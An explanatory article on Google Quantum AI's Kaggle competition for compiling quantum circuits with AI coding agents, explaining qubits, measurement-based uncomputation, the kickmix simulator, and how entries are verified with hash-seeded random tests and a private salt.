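# Google Quantum AI's Kaggle competition on compiling quantum circuits

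## What Google announced, and what compiling a quantum circuit means

In October 2026 Google Quantum AI, Google's quantum-computing research group, announced a public competition to reduce the computing resources that three quantum circuits need. A quantum circuit is a sequence of measurements and elementary operations, called gates, that a quantum computer applies to its quantum bits, or qubits. The three circuits are components of larger calculations in fusion physics, optimization and chemistry, and each accounts for most of the resources its calculation needs. Google designed the contest with AI coding agents in mind. These are programs, built on language models, that write code, run it, read the result and try again. An ordinary computer checks and scores every entry, so entrants don't need a quantum computer. The prize pool is $150,000.

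### The announcement

*Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the tasks, the reference circuits and the scoring formulas. The paper is dated 22 October, and all six authors work at Google Quantum AI in Santa Barbara, California. One of them, Ryan Babbush, directs Google's Quantum Algorithm & Applications team. According to his Google Research staff page, *Ryan Babbush*, the team's mandate includes building and open-sourcing tools for quantum compilation. Within days, *Google premia quem usar IA para simplificar circuitos quânticos* (Fraga, 2026) reported the launch and the prize money to Brazilian readers.

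The fusion task is to design a circuit that takes a number x and shifts the phase of a quantum state (explained below) by an amount proportional to 1/√x. This step accounts for most of the computation in simulations of electrons repelling one another in fusion fuel. The optimization task is to design a circuit that decodes errors in a Reed-Solomon code, a type of error-correcting code used on compact discs. This decoding accounts for most of the computation in a quantum optimization method called decoded quantum interferometry. The chemistry task is to design circuits that look up rotation angles in a table, for a simulation of FeMo-co, the iron-and-molybdenum cluster that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Google fixed the problem size for each task and supplied a baseline, a reference circuit for entrants to beat. It also released kickmix, a package for building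 and simulating the circuits, in its open-source Qualtran library.

The contest runs on Kaggle, a website owned by Google where organizations post a problem with a scoring rule and anyone can submit solutions. Google's *Now anyone can host a global AI challenge* lists data hosting, interactive notebooks and discussion forums among the tools Kaggle gives hosts. That page covers small events that users run themselves, for which Google caps prizes at $10,000. The quantum competition's prize pool is fifteen times that cap. Turnout for Kaggle contests varies a lot, but a well-advertised one can draw thousands of people. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a contest on improving a language model's reasoning that had more than 5,000 active participants in 4,000 teams. They wrote over 1,000 forum posts, and NVIDIA says many of the best insights came from those threads, where people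 compared failures and turned their experiments into work others could reuse.

Entrants in NVIDIA's contest trained a model, and their final ranking was based on a private leaderboard. In Google's contest, entrants submit the circuit itself (for the chemistry task, a set of circuits with some accompanying numbers), so nothing has to generalize from training data to unseen data. The circuit must do the required job, and its score measures the resources it would take to run.

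Khattar and colleagues invite anyone with an interest in AI-driven optimization, "regardless of quantum computing background". They cite ecdsa.fail, a public challenge that Eigen Labs opened on 30 May 2026, in which people competed to shrink a circuit that a future quantum computer would need to attack the signatures that protect Bitcoin. More than 100 people contributed, and Khattar and colleagues write that most of them had no quantum background and worked through AI coding agents. That is encouraging for outsiders, but some contributors had related expertise. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) lists the Ethereum Foundation, StarkWare and Trail of Bits among their affiliations, and people from these organizations may be new to quantum computing but are professional cryptographic engineers.

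The contest has a practical motive. Until recently, researchers designed circuits like these by hand, often spending months on one subroutine and proving it correct step by step. Automatic circuit optimizers existed, but they rework small stretches of a circuit and preserve the operation exactly. They don't replace one method of calculation with another, or give up a little accuracy to save resources. Khattar and colleagues argue that an AI agent can search through these larger changes if a fast test checks whether each attempt works and measures the resources it uses. In their own runs, coding agents improved significantly on the published baselines. The researchers expect further improvements, and they have promised to release their solutions when the competition ends. In the longer term, they hope to open quantum algorithm design to researchers and engineers from all fields.

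### Qubits, phases and gates

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit has two corresponding states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, and can also be in a weighted combination of them, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, called a superposition. The weights α and β, called amplitudes, are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the corresponding state.

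Several qubits together have one amplitude for every possible string of bits. Each string is called a basis state, and three qubits have eight of them, from |000⟩ to |111⟩. The number x in the fusion task occupies 22 qubits, so the register has 2²², or about 4.2 million, basis states, and a superposition can include all of them at once. A measurement returns only one string, so a quantum algorithm is useful only if it makes good answers likely.

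It does this through phase. A complex amplitude has a size and an angle, and the angle is its phase. Changing the phase of a basis state's amplitude doesn't affect the odds of an immediate measurement, which depend only on size, but it can affect whether amplitudes reinforce or cancel when later operations add them together. For example, the Hadamard gate, H, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying H twice to |0⟩ returns the qubit to |0⟩ with certainty, because the two contributions to |1⟩ cancel. A Z gate between the two Hadamards changes this result. Z only flips the sign of |1⟩, so a measurement right after it would still come out 50/50, but the second H now produces |1⟩ with certainty.

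A circuit that gets the bits right and the phases wrong is therefore broken. In the fusion and optimization tasks, the phases are the whole output, because the circuit must leave its input bits unchanged and attach the right phase to each basis state.

A gate acts on one or a few qubits at a time. Its effect on each basis state describes it fully, because its effect on a superposition follows by adding up the pieces. The X gate flips a bit. The CNOT gate flips a target bit if a control bit is 1. The Toffoli gate has two controls and flips the target only if both are 1, so it takes |a, b, c⟩ to |a, b, c ⊕ ab⟩, where ⊕ is addition without carrying (1 ⊕ 1 = 0). The T gate, like Z, changes only phase. It rotates the amplitude of |1⟩ by an eighth of a full circle.

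### Why scratch qubits have to be cleared

Every quantum gate is reversible, meaning that its output determines its input. Much of ordinary computing isn't reversible. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so you can't tell from a 0 which input produced it. The Toffoli gate computes AND reversibly by keeping the inputs, a and b. If the target qubit starts at 0, the gate writes a AND b there and leaves a and b unchanged. With enough spare qubits starting at 0, X, CNOT and Toffoli gates can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can.

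Long calculations produce intermediate results. An ordinary program overwrites them, but a reversible circuit can't, as Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) explained in a report on a related project at the AI company Anthropic. The circuit keeps them in scratch qubits, temporary working qubits that it must return to 0 before it ends.

Leaving scratch qubits dirty wastes memory and, worse, destroys the interference that the rest of the algorithm relies on. Suppose a data qubit is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, a scratch qubit is at 0, and a CNOT writes the data bit into the scratch qubit. The pair is now in (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, with the data qubit written first. If the circuit cleared the scratch qubit again, a Hadamard on the data qubit would give 0 every time, as in the earlier example. With the scratch qubit still dirty, the Hadamard gives (|00⟩ + |10⟩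 + |01⟩ − |11⟩)/2. The two terms in which the data qubit is 1 have opposite signs, but they can't cancel because their scratch bits differ, which makes them different basis states. Measuring the data qubit therefore returns 0 or 1 at random.

The simplest way to clear a scratch qubit is to reverse the calculation that filled it. Suppose a circuit has to flip a target when three bits a, b and c are all 1. One Toffoli writes a AND b into a scratch qubit. A second flips the target if the scratch qubit and c are both 1. A third, identical to the first, returns the scratch qubit to 0. Measurement-based uncomputation instead clears the scratch qubit by measuring it in a suitable way and then correcting any sign change the measurement introduced. In this example, that step needs no Toffoli, so the total falls from three to two.

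Cleaning also creates a tradeoff between memory and computation. If the circuit will need a AND b again later, the designer can keep the value in the scratch qubit until then, or free the qubit for other uses and compute the value again. A circuit with millions of gates involves a great many such decisions, and they affect one another.

### Logical qubits, and why Toffoli gates dominate the bill

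On good present-day hardware, an operation on physical qubits goes wrong about once in a thousand times, which would ruin a million-step calculation almost immediately. Error correction protects the calculation by spreading each logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly measuring certain combinations of them, which reveals errors without revealing the data. In the surface code, the best-studied scheme, a number d called the code distance sets the strength of the protection. A logical qubit takes roughly 2d² physical qubits, or about 1,250 at d = 25. The competition counts logical qubits.

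Error correction makes some gates much harder to perform than others. A surface-code machine can apply X, Z, H and CNOT to its encoded qubits fairly easily. These are called Clifford gates, and an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of them. A useful quantum computer therefore needs at least one non-Clifford gate, usually the T gate or the Toffoli. The surface code has no comparably direct way to apply either, so the machine prepares a helper state in a separate area, purifies it until it is reliable enough, and then uses it up to perform a single gate.

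Engineers call the area where this happens a factory. In *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ⟩ to 2|T⟩ transformation*, Gidney and Fowler designed one for the state that a Toffoli consumes. The CCZ in the title is a gate that flips the sign when three bits are all 1, and it becomes a Toffoli with a Hadamard on either side of the target. Their factory has a footprint of 12d by 6d and produces one state every 5.5d cycles, where a cycle is one round of error-checking measurements. At d = 25, that's one Toffoli about every 138 cycles, so a circuit with a million Toffolis would take one factory about 138 million cycles. Building more factories shortens the wait but takes up more of the machine.

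This is why people who estimate the resources a quantum calculation needs tend to reduce them to two numbers, the counts of logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits act as the circuit's working memory, and Toffoli gates account for much of its runtime, according to The Block. The ecdsa.fail challenge multiplied the two numbers to get its score, and the fusion task uses a very similar method. Other groups count T gates instead of Toffoli gates. In November 2026, Google Quantum AI and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published quantum algorithms found by AI agents that need fewer resources. For most of these algorithms, resources were measured as logical qubits times T gates, as Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026) reported.

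The fusion task counts four T gates as one Toffoli, which agrees with known constructions that build a Toffoli from four T gates. In the other direction, Gidney and Fowler get only two T states from one Toffoli-type state. Comparing a figure in T gates with a figure in Toffolis therefore requires knowing which conversion rate was used.

### What compilation is

Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), an account of the same DeepMind work, compares a quantum algorithm to a recipe and a circuit to the detailed instructions. Compiling turns the algorithm into the circuit. The recipe may contain a line such as "multiply these two numbers" or "shift the phase by 1/√x". The machine has no gate for either operation, so someone has to build each one from the gates it does have.

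More exactly, a compilation problem starts from a target operation U, a set of inputs on which the circuit has to be right, a tolerance for error, and a list of permitted gates. A solution is a finite sequence C of permitted gates, acting on the input qubits and some number of scratch qubits, such that

C (|x⟩|0…0⟩) ≈ (U|x⟩) |0…0⟩

for the inputs x in question, to within the tolerance. The zeros on the left are the scratch qubits at the start, and the zeros on the right express the demand that they end up clean. Any number of different sequences satisfy this condition. Optimizing the compilation means looking for one with a low cost, where the cost is some agreed function of the circuit, such as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffolis.

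Khattar and colleagues say a designer can choose among arithmetic decompositions, schedules for managing scratch qubits, and trade-offs in precision. The three-bit example above used scratch qubits. Each extra digit of precision in an intermediate result requires wider registers and longer additions, so a designer wants to carry as few digits as the tolerance allows. Savings are easiest to see in the arithmetic, and the baseline for the optimization task contains a small example.

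### One multiplication at two prices

The Reed-Solomon decoder works with numbers from a finite field of 4,096 elements. Each element is a string of 12 bits, read as the coefficients of a polynomial. Adding two elements means adding their coefficients without carrying, which needs only CNOT gates. Multiplying two elements means multiplying their polynomials and then reducing the result by a fixed rule. The reduction also needs only CNOTs, so the Toffolis all come from multiplying coefficients, since the product of two bits is their AND.

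The schoolbook method multiplies each of the 12 coefficients of one number by each of the 12 coefficients of the other. This takes 144 ANDs, and so 144 Toffoli gates.

Karatsuba's method, which dates from the 1960s, needs far fewer ANDs. It splits each polynomial into an upper and a lower half, A = A₁zʰ + A₀ and B = B₁zʰ + B₀. The product contains A₁B₁, A₀B₀ and the middle term A₁B₀ + A₀B₁. Computing these directly takes four half-size multiplications. Karatsuba's method takes three, because the middle term equals (A₁ + A₀)(B₁ + B₀) minus A₁B₁ and A₀B₀, which have already been computed. This requires some extra additions, but they use no Toffolis here. The same method then applies to the halves. Going from 12 coefficients to 6 and from 6 to 3 leaves nine multiplications of length 3. Splitting each of those into parts of length 2 and 1 reduces it to seven ANDs, for a total of 63.

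Google's reference circuit for the task uses a Karatsuba multiplier with 63 Toffoli gates. A 2025 paper by Khattar, Shutty and colleagues had already used a hand-tuned circuit that multiplies in the same field with 51 Toffolis, 19 percent fewer. Both multipliers compute the same function on every input.

A difference of twelve gates in the multiplier adds up because the decoder multiplies so often. The competition's reference decoder needs 5,725,461 Toffolis in all, against about 5.2 million for the 2025 version. Khattar and colleagues connect this gap of roughly half a million resource-intensive operations to the multiplier.

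### What compilation is not

*Intel se plně vrhá do kvantových počítačů*, a news roundup on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, describes the competition as compressing known circuits instead of seeking new algorithms. This is right about the overall quantum algorithm, because entrants in the optimization task can only supply a decoder that uses fewer resources for decoded quantum interferometry, not replace it with a better algorithm. The roundup also lists circuit depth, the number of steps that must follow one after another, among the things to reduce, but none of the three scores includes depth.

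Inside the subroutine, the line between compiling and changing the algorithm is much less sharp. The baseline for the fusion task makes a rough guess at 1/√x and then refines it, but Khattar and colleagues mention that one could instead use a single good polynomial approximation. In the decoding task, an entry may recover the errors one at a time or compute the required sign directly. Most computer scientists would call switching methods in either task a change of algorithm. The chemistry task goes further and lets entrants alter the numbers in the table, within a limit on the error. Entrants have to keep the subroutine's job the same, but they can change almost everything about how it does that job.

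"Compilation" also commonly means fitting a circuit to a particular machine. Brown University's *Brown's Miller-Dickson, Bidart win at MIT's 2025 Quantum Hackathon* (2025) describes a student team that worked on running quantum algorithms on computers made of neutral atoms arranged in zones, optimizing down to the level of physical instructions. At that level it matters which qubits sit next to each other and how the machine moves information between them. The Google competition leaves out these details and scores a plain list of gates on logical qubits, as if every qubit could interact with every other with no overhead. Khattar and colleagues concede that logical qubit and Toffoli counts are "coarse proxies" for the resources needed on real hardware, which also depend on the error-correcting code, the routing of qubits and how fast the control system reacts. They suggest that later benchmarks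 could score entries against a specific hardware design.

No one runs the winning circuits on a quantum computer, either. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that a better circuit can change the estimate of what a calculation needs without any change to the hardware. The reference decoder calls for 1,893 logical qubits. At the surface-code rate given above, that would come to more than two million physical qubits before counting any factories, far more than today's processors have, so any savings from this competition would apply to future machines.

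No machine can run the circuits, so someone has to verify them another way. DeepMind could not test the circuits in its November project on today's small quantum processors or on ordinary computers, and according to Infobae it therefore required a mathematical proof of every result. Google's competition doesn't need proofs because it allows only certain kinds of gate, and an ordinary computer can track their effect on any single basis state through the whole circuit.

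## Circuits that an ordinary computer can check

An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum circuit in principle, but most circuits soon need too much memory or time as they grow. The direct method stores one amplitude for every basis state, so n qubits take 2ⁿ complex numbers. Another method adds up the contributions of all the paths a calculation can take from input to output. It needs little memory, but the number of paths also grows exponentially, as Harrigan, Khattar and colleagues note in *Expressing and Analyzing Quantum Algorithms with Qualtran* (2024). Khattar and colleagues put the practical limit for checking a general circuit at roughly 40 qubits, and the baseline circuit for the fusion task has 260. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the state of 40 qubits fills about 18 terabytes, and every extra qubit doubles that.

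Researchers often test a small version of a circuit and trust the design to work at full size, which makes sense when the design is written for any number of qubits. The circuits in Google's contest are lists of gates for one fixed problem size, so they have no small version to test.

### Why comparing two circuits is hard

Checking a quantum circuit is believed to be hard in general, even when there is a trusted circuit to compare it with. Janzing, Wocjan and Beth (2003) proved in *"Identity check" is QMA-complete* that, given two lists of gates and no reason why they should match, deciding whether they do even approximately the same job is QMA-complete.

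NP is the class of problems for which an ordinary computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A large Sudoku, for example, may take a very long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid quickly. QMA is the quantum counterpart, in which the proposed solution is a quantum state and the checker is a quantum computer that may occasionally make a mistake. The complete problems are the hardest ones in a class, because a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

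With circuits, the state to check is evidence that two circuits differ. If they do the same job, running one forwards and then the other backwards returns every input unchanged, apart from a phase common to all of them. If they differ noticeably, some pair of states comes back with noticeably different phases, and a quantum computer given those two states can measure the difference. But computer scientists don't expect even a quantum computer to find such a pair quickly in every case.

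*Non-Identity Check Remains QMA-Complete for Short Circuits* (2009) proves the same result for circuits whose depth stays constant as the number of qubits grows, so short circuits are no easier to check in general. *Exact Non-identity check is NQP-complete* (2009) shows that checking exact equality is complete for a related class, NQP, and that finding the smallest circuit for an operation is at least as hard as anything in that class. All these results concern the worst case, and people do prove particular circuits correct, but the results make it very unlikely that anyone will write a fast checker that works on any circuit a stranger uploads.

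### Four kinds of instruction

Google's way around this is to accept only kickmix circuits. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, introduced the term in March 2026 for the circuits behind their estimate of what a quantum attack on Bitcoin's signatures would take. The name combines phase "kickback", an effect explained below, with the "mixing" of classical states. A kickmix circuit contains only four classes of instruction:

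| Class | Instructions | What a simulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible logic | X, CX, CCX, SWAP | Changes the stored bits |
| Phase gates | Z, CZ, CCZ, Z_POW, NEG | Leaves the bits alone and updates the phase |
| Measurement and reset | HMR, R | Sets a qubit to 0 and, if it held 1, flips the sign at random |
| Classical bit operations | BIT_STORE0, BIT_STORE1, BIT_INVERT | Sets or inverts an ordinary bit |

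CX is the CNOT gate, and CCX is the Toffoli gate. SWAP exchanges two qubits. CZ flips the sign of the amplitude if both its qubits are 1, and CCZ does the same for three qubits. Z_POW rotates the phase by a chosen angle if its qubit is 1. HMR applies a Hadamard gate, measures the qubit and resets it to 0. R resets a qubit that the circuit should already have returned to 0. Any instruction can also depend on classical bits, such as a CZ that runs only if an earlier measurement gave 1.

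Each of these instructions turns a basis state into a single basis state, possibly with a different phase. A simulator that starts from a basis state therefore stores only one bit per qubit, the classical bits, and one phase. For the decoder baseline, the simulator stores 1,893 bits for the qubits instead of 2¹⁸⁹³ amplitudes. Its running time is proportional to the number of instructions.

On a real machine the input would be a superposition, but the results for basis states settle that case too. If a circuit takes every basis state |x⟩ to e^{iθ(x)}|x⟩, it takes

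Σ αₓ|x⟩ to Σ αₓ e^{iθ(x)}|x⟩

for any amplitudes αₓ. Nobody has to simulate the superposition itself. HMR needs a closer look, though, because measuring a qubit can destroy a superposition.

### Erasing a temporary AND

Suppose a circuit has two data bits, x₁ and x₂, and has used a Toffoli to write their AND into a scratch qubit. If the data qubits began in an equal superposition of all four values, the state is now

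½(|00⟩|0⟩ + |01⟩|0⟩ + |10⟩|0⟩ + |11⟩|1⟩),

with the scratch qubit written last. The circuit no longer needs the AND and has to return the scratch qubit to 0. A second Toffoli would do it.

Simply measuring the scratch qubit would ruin the data. The result would be the AND itself, and three times out of four it would be 0, which would eliminate |11⟩ from the superposition. HMR avoids this by first applying a Hadamard to the scratch qubit. With the terms grouped by scratch value, the state becomes

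(1/√2) [ ½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)|0⟩ + ½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ − |11⟩)|1⟩ ].

Now the measurement result, b, is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the data bits are, so it gives no information about them. If b is 0, the data qubits are back in their original superposition. If b is 1, all four terms are still there, but |11⟩ has a minus sign, which a CZ on the two data qubits removes. HMR resets the scratch qubit in either case.

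The same thing happens with any temporary value f(x) that depends only on the remaining qubits:

|x⟩|f(x)⟩ → (−1)^{b·f(x)} |x⟩|0⟩.

This sign is the phase kickback in the name. When f is an AND, a CZ gate removes it. The CZ uses no T gates and is needed only half the time, whereas a Toffoli takes four to seven T gates, depending on the construction, as Yang and Yuan explain in *MBUndo* (2026). Addition creates a temporary AND for each carry, and erasing those ANDs by measurement halved the number of T gates that quantum addition needs.

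The saving varies a lot with f, because the correction may need T gates of its own when f takes many gates to compute. Yang and Yuan discuss a general rule that runs the whole reverse calculation only when b is 1. This halves the average number of gates used for the reversal, but it gives wrong results if the circuit has changed the data in the meantime or if f occupies several scratch qubits. Their software looks for places where a measurement is safe and works out a correction for each. On 22 benchmark circuits, its simpler method used an average of 36.5 percent fewer T gates than an existing tool that clears scratch qubits by reversing the calculation.

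The saving is much larger for table lookups. To clear the output of a lookup, the circuit measures every output qubit with HMR. An address picks up a minus sign if its table entry has a 1 in an odd number of the positions where the measurement gave 1. Since the table is fixed, an ordinary computer can list these addresses, and a smaller lookup then flips their signs back. By the formulas in Qualtran, a basic lookup in a table of 1,024 entries takes 1,022 Toffolis. With 37 scratch qubits, clearing the output can take as few as 63, regardless of how many bits each entry has.

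### When the correction is missing

Gidney (2019), in *Verifying Measurement Based Uncomputation*, describes having trouble testing this lookup method. Microsoft's quantum programming language Q# had a full simulator, which needed exponentially more computing resources as circuits grew, and a fast one that handled only reversible logic. The fast one couldn't process his measurements, so he had to choose between an efficient circuit and one he could check at full size. He solved this by having the fast simulator track the phase.

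The phase of a single basis state makes no difference by itself, but Gidney points out that the circuit will eventually run on superpositions. In the AND example, suppose the designer forgets the CZ. If the next step is a Hadamard on each data qubit, the correct state always gives 00, while the state with the minus sign gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 with equal probability.

The simulator can find this mistake without the superposition. If the input is x₁ = x₂ = 1, the scratch qubit holds 1. At the HMR instruction the simulator draws a random bit b and, because the scratch qubit is 1, flips the stored sign if b is 1. No CZ flips it back, so half of the runs on this input end with the right bits but the wrong phase. On the other three inputs the scratch qubit holds 0 and no error occurs. A randomly chosen input therefore exposes the missing gate with probability 1/8, and the chance that 64 such tests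 all miss the error is about 1 in 5,000.

Similarly, if a circuit uses R to reset a qubit that still holds 1, the simulator flips the sign at random, so designers can't get rid of unwanted values by resetting them. An error that affects only a few inputs is harder to catch. Gidney recommends letting designers choose the simulated measurement results so they can test particular corner cases.

### Which calculations qualify

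An adder is a kickmix circuit because binary addition consists of ANDs and XORs, which become Toffolis and CNOTs, and the carries are temporary values that HMR can erase. A table lookup, or QROM, works like a lookup on an ordinary computer, except that the address can be in superposition. The Reed-Solomon decoder is an ordinary decoding algorithm in reversible form. The reference version computes the error values and applies Z gates to selected bits of them to produce the required sign. The fusion baseline computes 1/√x arithmetically and then applies one Z_POW to each bit of the result.

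The quantum Fourier transform, a standard step in many quantum algorithms, does not qualify. It takes a basis state of n qubits to a superposition of all 2ⁿ basis states, with phases that depend on the input, and a simulator with one bit per qubit can't store the result. General state preparation doesn't qualify either, because it turns |0…0⟩ into a chosen superposition. HMR contains a Hadamard, but it measures the qubit immediately afterward, so no superposition is left for later instructions to act on.

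A circuit becomes hard to simulate when it can freely use both Hadamards and Toffolis, because together they can approximate any quantum computation. Clifford circuits can contain any number of Hadamards, and kickmix circuits any number of Toffolis, without becoming hard to simulate. *Classical verification of quantum circuits containing few basis changes* (Demarie, Ouyang and Fitzsimons, 2016) sorts circuits by how many layers of Fourier transforms they contain. With no layers, a circuit of reversible logic can solve only problems that an ordinary computer can also solve efficiently. One layer adds only the ability to generate random numbers. Two layers are enough to factor integers efficiently, which no one knows how to do on an ordinary computer.

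Some constructions combine a kickmix circuit with a register that a kickmix simulator can't represent. For example, Harrigan and colleagues describe rotating a qubit's phase by adding a number into a register in a special superposition, the phase-gradient state. The adder is a kickmix circuit, but the simulator can't run it on this register, which is not in a basis state.

The restriction also rules out some circuits with fewer gates. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, the DeepMind project from November, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had agents look for a circuit that computes the arcsine function. Using only kickmix gates, which allowed checks within seconds, the agents reached 4,152 T gates on 100 qubits. The researchers then lifted the restriction and required a formal proof instead. The agents found a way to do one component, a coefficient lookup,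 with 33 percent fewer gates, and the total fell by about 11 percent, to 3,698 T gates on the same number of qubits.

### Classical parts of quantum algorithms

Nobody needs a quantum computer to run a kickmix circuit on a single input, because an ordinary computer can follow every step. The advantage of a quantum computer comes from running the circuit on a superposition of inputs and then making the results interfere, which happens outside the kickmix circuit.

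Babbush and colleagues' attack on Bitcoin's signatures is an example. The step that uses the most gates adds points on an elliptic curve, which is an ordinary calculation, and the full algorithm repeats it 28 times. The algorithm also needs a quantum Fourier transform to extract the answer, but that takes a negligible number of gates compared with the millions used for arithmetic. In decoded quantum interferometry, the method behind the optimization task, the decoder clears a register of errors from a superposition. This is useful only because a Fourier transform then makes good solutions more likely to appear when the machine measures the result.

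In chemistry, the parts that a kickmix simulator can check are less cleanly separated from the rest. The table lookups are kickmix, but they are interspersed with state preparations and rotations that the simulator can't check. Khattar and colleagues leave those operations out of the submitted circuits and use formulas to estimate the resources they require.

The simulator therefore tests only the submitted part. The claims that the whole algorithm works and that the part does the right job within it depend on the published mathematics.

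### Building circuits with Qualtran and kickmix

Qualtran is a Python library for describing quantum algorithms and estimating how many gates and qubits they need. Harrigan and colleagues wrote it because researchers were making these estimates by hand, in appendices that ran to 16, 37 and 41 pages in three papers they cite. A Qualtran program is made of "bloqs", which can be as small as one gate or as large as a whole algorithm. Each bloq can be broken down into smaller ones, and the library adds up their gates and qubits. It can count the gates in an algorithm with hundreds of millions of them in seconds, because it counts a repeated bloq once and reuses the answer. It also raises an error if a program uses the same quantum data twice or leaves it unused, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow data to be copied or deleted.

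The 2024 version could test reversible logic on classical inputs, using Python code in which a bloq's author states what the bloq does to them. The new kickmix package works at a lower level, simulating every instruction in the finished circuit. It's written in C++ for speed, and entrants or their agents use it from Python.

The package supplies adders, comparators, table lookups, finite-field arithmetic and temporary ANDs, so entrants don't have to place each gate by hand. Each comes with a matching routine that erases the result by measurement. The package also allocates scratch qubits within a limit that the user sets, and reuses freed ones in later steps. It simplifies gates automatically. For example, if one control of a Toffoli is a classical bit, the package replaces the Toffoli with a CNOT that runs only when that bit is 1, which uses far fewer resources. Interactive charts show how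 many qubits and Toffolis each part of a circuit uses.

The simulator gets much of its speed from bit-packing. A processor normally works on 64 bits at a time, so one 64-bit word can hold the value of a qubit in 64 test runs. One XOR between two words carries out a CNOT in all 64 runs, and a Toffoli takes an AND and an XOR. With the wider registers on many processors, a batch can reach 512 runs. For Z_POW, however, the simulator updates the runs one after another, because each needs its own precise phase.

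Khattar and colleagues report that, on one processor core, the package builds circuits at 2×10⁷ instructions per second and simulates them at 6×10¹⁰. The simulation rate counts an instruction once for every run it acts on. The package built an 86-million-gate decoding circuit in under 5 seconds and checked a decoder on 102,400 inputs in 150 seconds. An agent can therefore change a circuit of this size and find out within minutes whether it still works.

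Comparing two circuits can be hard even when each is fast to simulate. Deciding whether two ordinary logic circuits agree on every input is coNP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve every problem in NP. The fusion task has only 3,133,452 valid inputs, so the checker can run them all. The decoder's input is 840 bits long, so 102,400 tests cover almost none of the possible inputs.

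## What "verified" means in this competition

Someone who calls a circuit "verified" may have run it on every valid input, run it on a random sample of inputs, or proved mathematically that it is correct. Google's competition tests circuits on every valid input in the fusion and chemistry tasks and on a random sample in the optimization task, and it doesn't require proofs.

Testing a circuit on randomly drawn inputs is called fuzz testing. It can show that a circuit rarely fails, but not that it never does. The optimization task allows rare failures, so an entrant can use fewer Toffoli gates by accepting a decoder that is wrong on a few inputs, for example because it drops small carry bits or stops a loop early. The score includes a penalty that grows with the failure rate, ε, which is the probability that the circuit gives a wrong result on a test run with a randomly drawn input.

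A single run tries only one set of random measurement results and can miss a fault, so the checker runs every input 64 times. If a sign correction is missing, the chance that all 64 runs on an affected input pass is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. A fault that appears only for a rare combination of measurement results is more likely to pass all 64 runs.

### Three checks on every run

In each run the checker sets the input qubits to one basis state, simulates the circuit and compares the result with the right answer. The run counts as a failure unless it passes three checks:

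1. The input and output registers hold the right bits.
2. Every scratch qubit is back at 0.
3. The phase matches the target, within a tolerance set for the task.

The ecdsa.fail challenge used the same checks. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the challenge's organizers and participants, points out that comparing output bits would not reveal dirty scratch qubits or leftover phases. In Google's fusion and optimization tasks, the phase is the whole output, so even an empty circuit would pass the first two checks on every run.

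The checker also needs the right answer. For the fusion task, it computes 1/√x with exact integer arithmetic. For the optimization task, it selects the errors first and computes the decoder's input from them, so it doesn't have to decode anything. The submitted circuit receives that input but not the errors.

### Where the test inputs come from

Khattar and colleagues derive the test inputs from the entry itself. The checker runs the submitted file through SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any file into a string of 256 bits, and seeds a pseudorandom number generator with that string. Changing even one byte of the file gives an unrelated string and so a fresh set of tests, which means an entrant who tailors a circuit to its tests gets different ones. If the tests were fixed and public, an entrant could submit a circuit that works only on those inputs. Google could keep a fixed set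 secret, but then it would have to guard a large file, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results.

This applies the Fiat-Shamir heuristic. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir were studying how people could prove their identity by answering random challenges. They replaced the questioner with a hash function, so the proof no longer required interaction. The method is a heuristic because its security argument treats the hash function's output as truly random.

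Babbush and colleagues applied it to quantum circuits in March 2026, with a related hash function and 9,024 test inputs. They had a special reason to use it because they were keeping their circuit secret. They published their estimates with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that lets anyone confirm the circuit passed its tests without learning what the circuit is.

The method has a weakness if entrants can compute the hash themselves. Adding instructions that do nothing gives the circuit new tests without changing its function, so an entrant can keep altering the file until it gets tests the circuit passes. This happened at ecdsa.fail. It works only if the circuit's failure rate is low enough. A circuit that fails on 0.1 percent of inputs passes 9,024 random tests about once in 8,300 tries, which a computer can easily run, but one that fails on 1 percent would need more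 than 2¹²⁸ tries, far too many for any computer.

Long and colleagues checked how much this had distorted the results. They retested selected circuits from different stages of the challenge on the same 50,000 random inputs, and the success rates were close to 100 percent. The circuits did contain errors, but dividing each score by the success rate barely changed the trend, so hidden errors don't account for the progress. They also adapted one of the best circuits for use in a full attack, and this version was right on 99.81 percent of 100,000 random inputs.

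Google's competition closes this gap with a private salt, a secret value that the checker combines with the hash before seeding the generator. Entrants can't work out their tests in advance, so they would need a new submission for each new set of tests. Once Google publishes the salt, anyone can regenerate the tests and check the results.

### What a clean record certifies

If a circuit's failure rate is ε, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Khattar and colleagues ask how large ε could be before a clean record became almost impossible, which they define as a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The answer is

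ε ≈ ln(2¹²⁸)/N ≈ 88.7/N.

If a circuit has no failures in 10,240 runs, its failure rate is below 1 percent at a confidence level of 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸. If it has no failures in 102,400 runs, its failure rate is below 0.1 percent at the same confidence level.

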